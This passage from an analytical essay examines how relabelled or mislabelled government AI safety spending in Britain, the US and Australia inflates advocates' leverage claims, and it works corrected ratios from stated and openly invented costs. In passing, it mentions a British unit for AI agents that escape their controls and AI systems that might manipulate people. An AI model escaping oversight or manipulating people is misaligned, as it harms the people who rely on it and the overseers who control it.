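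Spending can be tracked through a renaming by following the organisation and its budget line, with a dated list of every name each has used. When a budget heading changes, statisticians usually ask for one year of figures under both the old and new versions, to show how much of any jump comes from the heading. Governments rarely provide both sets for AI, which can lead to misleading figures such as DSIT's zero for AISI in 2024–25. The House draft would make the American centre easier to track, whatever its name, by requiring an annual report to Congress on its budget, goals and priorities.

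## What does mislabelled spending do to claims that advocacy moved large budgets?

Advocates and their funders often measure success by the public money that followed a campaign. A leverage claim expresses this as a ratio of public money to advocacy spending. Budget records can't show whether a campaign caused a decision, but even if we assume for now that the campaigns had some effect, it still matters whether advocates have named the right sum.

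### What advocates and funders have claimed

Few advocates publish a ratio. Most name a sum beside an account of their own work and leave the reader to connect the two.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made the most direct claim in its 2024 year-end newsletter, *AISN #45*. It wrote that its lobbying arm had "successfully advocated for $10M in funding for the US AI Safety Institute" by organising a bipartisan letter from members of Congress. This claim is better than most because it names the right body and includes only the money meant for it. But the $10 million was a maximum, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out in 2024, so the institute may have received less.

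MacKenzie made a looser claim about NIST in the January 2026 statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The statement describes a letter that the group organised the year before, with about two dozen signatories, in support of more money for NIST. The next paragraph reports $55 million for NIST's AI work and a rise in NIST's whole budget from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. MacKenzie did not write that the letter caused either, but most readers would probably make the link. They could credit the group with $55 million or with the whole increase of about $690 million, nearly all of which is earmarks for outside projects.

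The group had also campaigned for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on chips, and for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time. The bill gave the bureau $235 million and the research resource $30 million. Neither is a safety budget, but a donor could easily think the bill provided a total of $320 million for "AI risk".

Other people can inflate a claim further. In *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on a vendor's blog, Cummings (2026) wrote that CAISI itself had received the $55 million and called the money an operating budget.

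In Britain the claim is about defending a budget. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, for polling and press work to protect the country's AI safety institutions, including AISI. Founders Pledge argues that defending them now "still costs far less than rebuilding" them later. It gives no ratio, but comparing AISI's £240 million with the grant would give about 3,000 to 1.

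These claims rest on an argument that philanthropists also make in other fields. In a report on its climate fund, Founders Pledge (2025) quotes its researcher Ackva, who puts climate philanthropy at about 1/200th of all climate spending and advises donors to back groups that are "leveraging the large public societal resources that are being spent". The argument is sound if the larger pool pays for what the donor cares about, which for AI safety depends on whether the spending is labelled accurately.

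Some leverage claims don't involve public money. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, estimates in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that new donors can find opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its main partner. It also says that some grantees limit how much they take from any one source, so each dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. A budget audit can't test either estimate, and multiplying them by a public-money ratio would count the same result twice. For example, if two donors each give £1 million to a campaign and each claims the resulting £240 million, their claims add up to £480 million.

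### The corrected ratio

The claimed ratio is the public money in the announcement divided by the cost of the advocacy. A corrected ratio keeps the same cost but replaces the announced sum:

corrected ratio = (money spent × public part × new part × relevant share) ÷ advocacy cost

**Money spent**, or the outturn, can be well below the amount announced. India cut its AI mission's first-year budget by more than two-thirds during the year. Until the accounts come out, an advocate can use the allocation as a placeholder but should label it as one.

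Many funds mix government money with gifts from companies and foundations. Governments supplied at most 79 percent of the Alignment Project's £27 million, for example, so an advocate who claims to have moved £27 million of public money overstates the amount by at least £5.6 million.

The new part of a budget is the fraction that wasn't already running under another heading, so counting only that part removes the effect of relabelling. AISI's £69.0 million for 2025–26 looks entirely new in DSIT's research table, but if the institute spent £50 million the year before, the new part is 28 percent. For the EU's AI Office, the new part may be close to zero, because the Commission took the €46.5 million from existing budgets.

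The relevant share is normally a range, so the corrected ratio is too. The share should be estimated for the new money, since governments often spend additions differently from the original budget. The estimated share is 40 to 80 percent for AISI's in-house budget, but it may be only 27 to 53 percent for the extra £120 million announced in October 2026.

Every factor needs the same care, because each is a share of what remains after the previous one is applied. Suppose a £100 million fund is 60 percent public and 30 percent of its projects, by value, concern catastrophic risk. Multiplying these gives £18 million of public money for catastrophic-risk work. But the actual amount could be anywhere from zero, if private donors paid for all of those projects, to £30 million, if the government did.

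A pledge from November 2024 shows how much correcting for mislabelled spending can remove. *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, welcomed the $11 million that delegates pledged at the network's first meeting. The money was for research on protecting people from fraud and from deepfakes made without their consent. According to the trade association SIIA, South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years and the US Agency for International Development had allocated $3.8 million. Those two sums total $11.0 million, so the private foundation contributions that SIIA also lists were probably additional.

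Some of the American part may never have been spent, since the US government shut the aid agency down the following year. Even if every delegate had kept the promise, the relevant share would be close to zero. Someone who had spent $100,000 lobbying for the network could have claimed to move $110 for every dollar, but the corrected figure would be about zero.

### What counts as the cost

Correcting for mislabelled spending doesn't change the cost of the advocacy, but advocates can get that wrong too. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A donor who supported the organisation that year paid for both campaigns, so dividing $10 million by the cost of one letter overstates the return on their donation. That calculation would be reasonable only if the donor had funded just the letter.

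Coalitions make this worse. If each of the two dozen signatories of the NIST letter claimed credit for the full $55 million, the claims would total about $1.3 billion. A cost-effectiveness estimate has to either include the whole coalition's costs in the denominator or credit each member with only part of the money.

### Two examples with invented costs

The public sums in this table are real, but the advocacy costs are invented because no source gives the cost of the campaigns for the British and American budgets.

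| Sum counted | UK, £2m of advocacy (invented) | Ratio | US, $1m of advocacy (invented) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole announcement | £240m over four years | 120 | $55m for one year | 55 |
| Safety body only | £240m | 120 | Up to $10m | At most 10 |
| Relevant share of that | £96m–£192m | 48–96 | Up to $2m–$5m | At most 2–5 |
| Change from the earlier budget, whatever its purpose | −£24m | −12 | $4m for NIST's AI work, about zero for CAISI | 4, or about zero |

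The British announcement holds up fairly well after the first corrections. All of the £240 million is public money, it goes to the right institute, and the example assumes that AISI will spend it all. If 40 to 80 percent of the spending is relevant, the ratio falls from 120 to between 48 and 96, which a donor would still consider very good. That share describes the in-house work, so applying it to the whole budget is a simplification.

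The result is very different if we measure the change in spending over time. AISI's planned budget for 2025–26 was £66 million, which comes to £264 million over four years. The £240 million is therefore a cut of £24 million, which gives the campaign a ratio of minus 12. The February revision to £69.0 million would make the cut £36 million.

Assuming the advocacy had some effect, a negative ratio means that the £240 million doesn't measure that effect, not that the advocacy destroyed money. The advocates may have prevented a deeper cut, as Founders Pledge hopes its grant will do. The effect would then be the money the Treasury would otherwise have cut. If it had been about to halve AISI's £60 million a year, the campaign saved £120 million over four years, so the ratio is 60 before allowing for relevance and 24 to 48 after. An outsider can't check what the Treasury would have done, though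 a leaked or published draft settlement from before the campaign would help a good deal.

The right baseline also depends on when a campaign began. People who pressed for a British safety institute before 2023 can fairly compare its budget with zero, because it didn't exist yet, but they then have to include in their costs what they and others have since spent to keep it going. People who started in 2025, when the institute already existed, should count only what has changed since then.

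The October 2026 announcement raises the estimated return. If AISI receives the additional £120 million within the same four years, its total rises to £360 million, £96 million more than the 2025–26 rate would have given it. Applying the two relevant shares to that increase gives about £22–45 million more for catastrophic-risk work. That is 11 to 22 times the cost of a £2 million campaign, which is still good but far below 120 times. The Treasury has not said what period the money covers, so part of the £120 million could come after those four years.

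In the American example, most of the drop in the ratio comes before anyone classifies projects. The claimed ratio of 55 depends on counting all of NIST's AI money as safety money, but Congress allowed CAISI at most $10 million of it, so the ratio is at most 10. Since an estimated 20 to 50 percent of CAISI's work passes the test, the ratio falls further, to at most 2 to 5.

The amount the campaign moved is smaller still if only the increase in funding counts. The floor guaranteed NIST's AI work only $4 million more than in 2025, and CAISI was probably already getting about $10 million a year. By this measure, the $1 million campaign moved between $0 and $1 million for CAISI, and perhaps $500,000 at most for catastrophic-risk work.

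The advocates can fairly reply that the administration had proposed cuts to NIST for that year and Congress refused them. On that account, the campaign, like the British one, protected existing money and didn't add any. But to justify the ratio of 55, they would need evidence that NIST's AI work in particular was going to disappear. NIST's laboratories lost funding in 2026 while its AI line grew, so AI was probably one of the safer parts of the agency.

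A donor can compare these figures with paying for research directly. A pound given to a good alignment project funds about a pound of catastrophic-risk work, a ratio of 1. If a campaign deserves only a tenth of the credit, a corrected ratio of 48 falls to 4.8, still well above direct funding, while a corrected ratio of 2 falls to 0.2, well below it. Both campaigns looked excellent on the announced sums, so the donor would have had no reason to treat them differently.

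### An Australian example with a published cost

Part of the cost of advocacy in Australia is publicly known. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $582,000 over two years to Good Ancestors, which campaigns for policies to reduce catastrophic risks. In November 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute, and it has committed A$29.9 million to it. *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a press release from the coalition Australians for AI Safety, describes the decision as "responding to calls" that Australia's AI safety community had made since 2023. The coalition's spokesperson, Greg Sadler, is the chief executive of Good Ancestors.

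At A$1 = $0.65, the institute's budget is about $19.4 million, or 33 times the two grants. But Good Ancestors had other income. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, it wrote that it didn't want more than half its money to come from a single donor, and that about 80 percent of its effort went on AI safety. If it kept to that limit, it had at least $1.16 million over the two years and spent at least $930,000 of it on AI. The ratio is then at most 21 to 1, and lower if other campaigners' costs are included.

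The relevant share is unknown because there is no published list of projects to classify. If it is similar to CAISI's share, which is 20 to 50 percent, the ratio is at most 4 to 10.

A leverage claim could also include a much bigger Australian sum. *Nathan Ashby*, a page on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki that reproduces posts from a blog with a grant programme, describes an attempt to amend a bill on a $4.5 billion emergency fund so that the fund could cover longer-term risks. Good Ancestors, whose work followed on from Ashby's, later reported that its lobbying had opened a government fund, presumably the same one, to projects on catastrophic risk. The blog's programme also gave Sadler $65,000, and comparing the whole fund with that grant would give a ratio of about 45,000 to 1.

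A rule change makes a project eligible for money without giving it any. The amount that the change moved is the value of the grants that the fund has since made for catastrophic risks and wouldn't have made under the old rules. That amount may be large or zero, and grant records should eventually show it.

### Objections to counting only catastrophic-risk work

Standards and evaluation capacity may help later. Founders Pledge points out that one model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers don't record their conditions, so officials can't build on each other's findings. It gave $63,000 to a group that had written a common format for results, which CAISI has adopted. Coefficient Giving makes a similar case for benchmarks it paid for, such as Cybench, which testers now use to check new models for cyber risks before release. Both funders are worried about catastrophe,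 and both paid for work that an auditor would probably classify as standards or general evaluation.

This is a good reason not to treat standards money as waste, and the upper estimate of the relevant share already includes evaluation work with an unclear purpose. An analyst could also give standards work a partial weight, as long as the weight is stated. In the American example, a 10 percent weight on the $45 million outside CAISI adds $4.5 million, roughly the maximum contribution from CAISI's own work. The result would then depend mainly on a number somebody picked, which is also the problem with the 40 percent markers for climate aid.

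Some evidence also counts against a generous weight. The Center for AI Safety found in 2024 that scores on most safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so much of what is called safety measurement may be measuring capability. This matters less for tests of whether a model can help make a weapon, because those tests are meant to measure capability.

Advocates may not care much what $10 million buys this year if it creates a labelled office that can grow. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes CAISI's funding as precarious and its resources as inadequate, and proposes a much stronger national centre. The Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney argued in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026) for up to A$100 million a year for the new institute, more than three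 times as much each year as the government had committed in total. Such requests are easier to make when an institute already exists.

Some initial funding has grown. CAISI's budget would more than double under the 2027 request, Canada has promised its institute another C$50 million, and AISI got an extra £120 million. But NSF ran its safe-AI programme for two rounds and then archived it, and the Alignment Project had no second round in 2026. An office can also survive but change direction, as CAISI did when the commerce secretary gave it the job of opposing foreign regulation.

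Budget growth should be counted in the ratio when it happens, along with the cost of the advocacy that followed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's second letter, in April 2026, was another campaign for the same budget line, so its cost belongs in the denominator. Someone who has to decide before the growth happens can use a probability. If Congress had a 30 percent chance (an invented figure) of granting the $16 million increase for CAISI, the foothold would be worth an expected $4.8 million, before any discount for relevance.

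Unlabelled work may make the true total larger. The American taskforce on testing AI for national security draws on the Energy Department and other agencies that don't report what they spend on it. In Britain, AISI's budget excludes the £40 million unit for AI agents that escape their controls.

All of this should count in an estimate of what governments spend on catastrophic risk. It belongs in a leverage claim only if the campaign helped cause it, and the letters about NIST's budget contained no request to the Energy Department. An advocate who did lobby for the British unit can add its funding to the numerator and apply the same four factors. Unlabelled work can also lower a leverage ratio, because a government creates nothing new when it moves work it already funded under another heading into a safety institute.

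**The coders' priorities may affect the share.** Founders Pledge describes $1.16 million in grants, of which $700,000, or 60 percent, pays for tests of whether models manipulate people. It includes these tests in a fund for global catastrophic risks because an AI system that people rely on could one day use manipulation to do great harm. The estimate for AISI treats research on human influence as doubtful. Moving that research to "clearly" raises the lower end of AISI's share from 40 to 45 percent, and the British ratio from 48 to 54.

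Cyber misuse matters much more. It accounts for an assumed 20 percent of AISI's in-house spending, so counting it as clearly safety raises the lower ratio from 48 to 72, while excluding it lowers the upper ratio from 96 to 72. Two honest coders could report these figures without noticing that they disagree about one category. Publishing the verdict on each project lets readers change it and recalculate the ratios.

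Someone who cares mainly about discrimination can use the same formula with a different relevant share. That share would be close to zero for AISI, since ministers dropped bias from its remit, but could be quite high for Canada's research grants. The other three factors wouldn't change, because what a government spent, who paid, and whether the money was new don't depend on anyone's priorities. The fall from 55 to at most 10 in the American example doesn't depend on them either, because it follows from the limit Congress set for CAISI.
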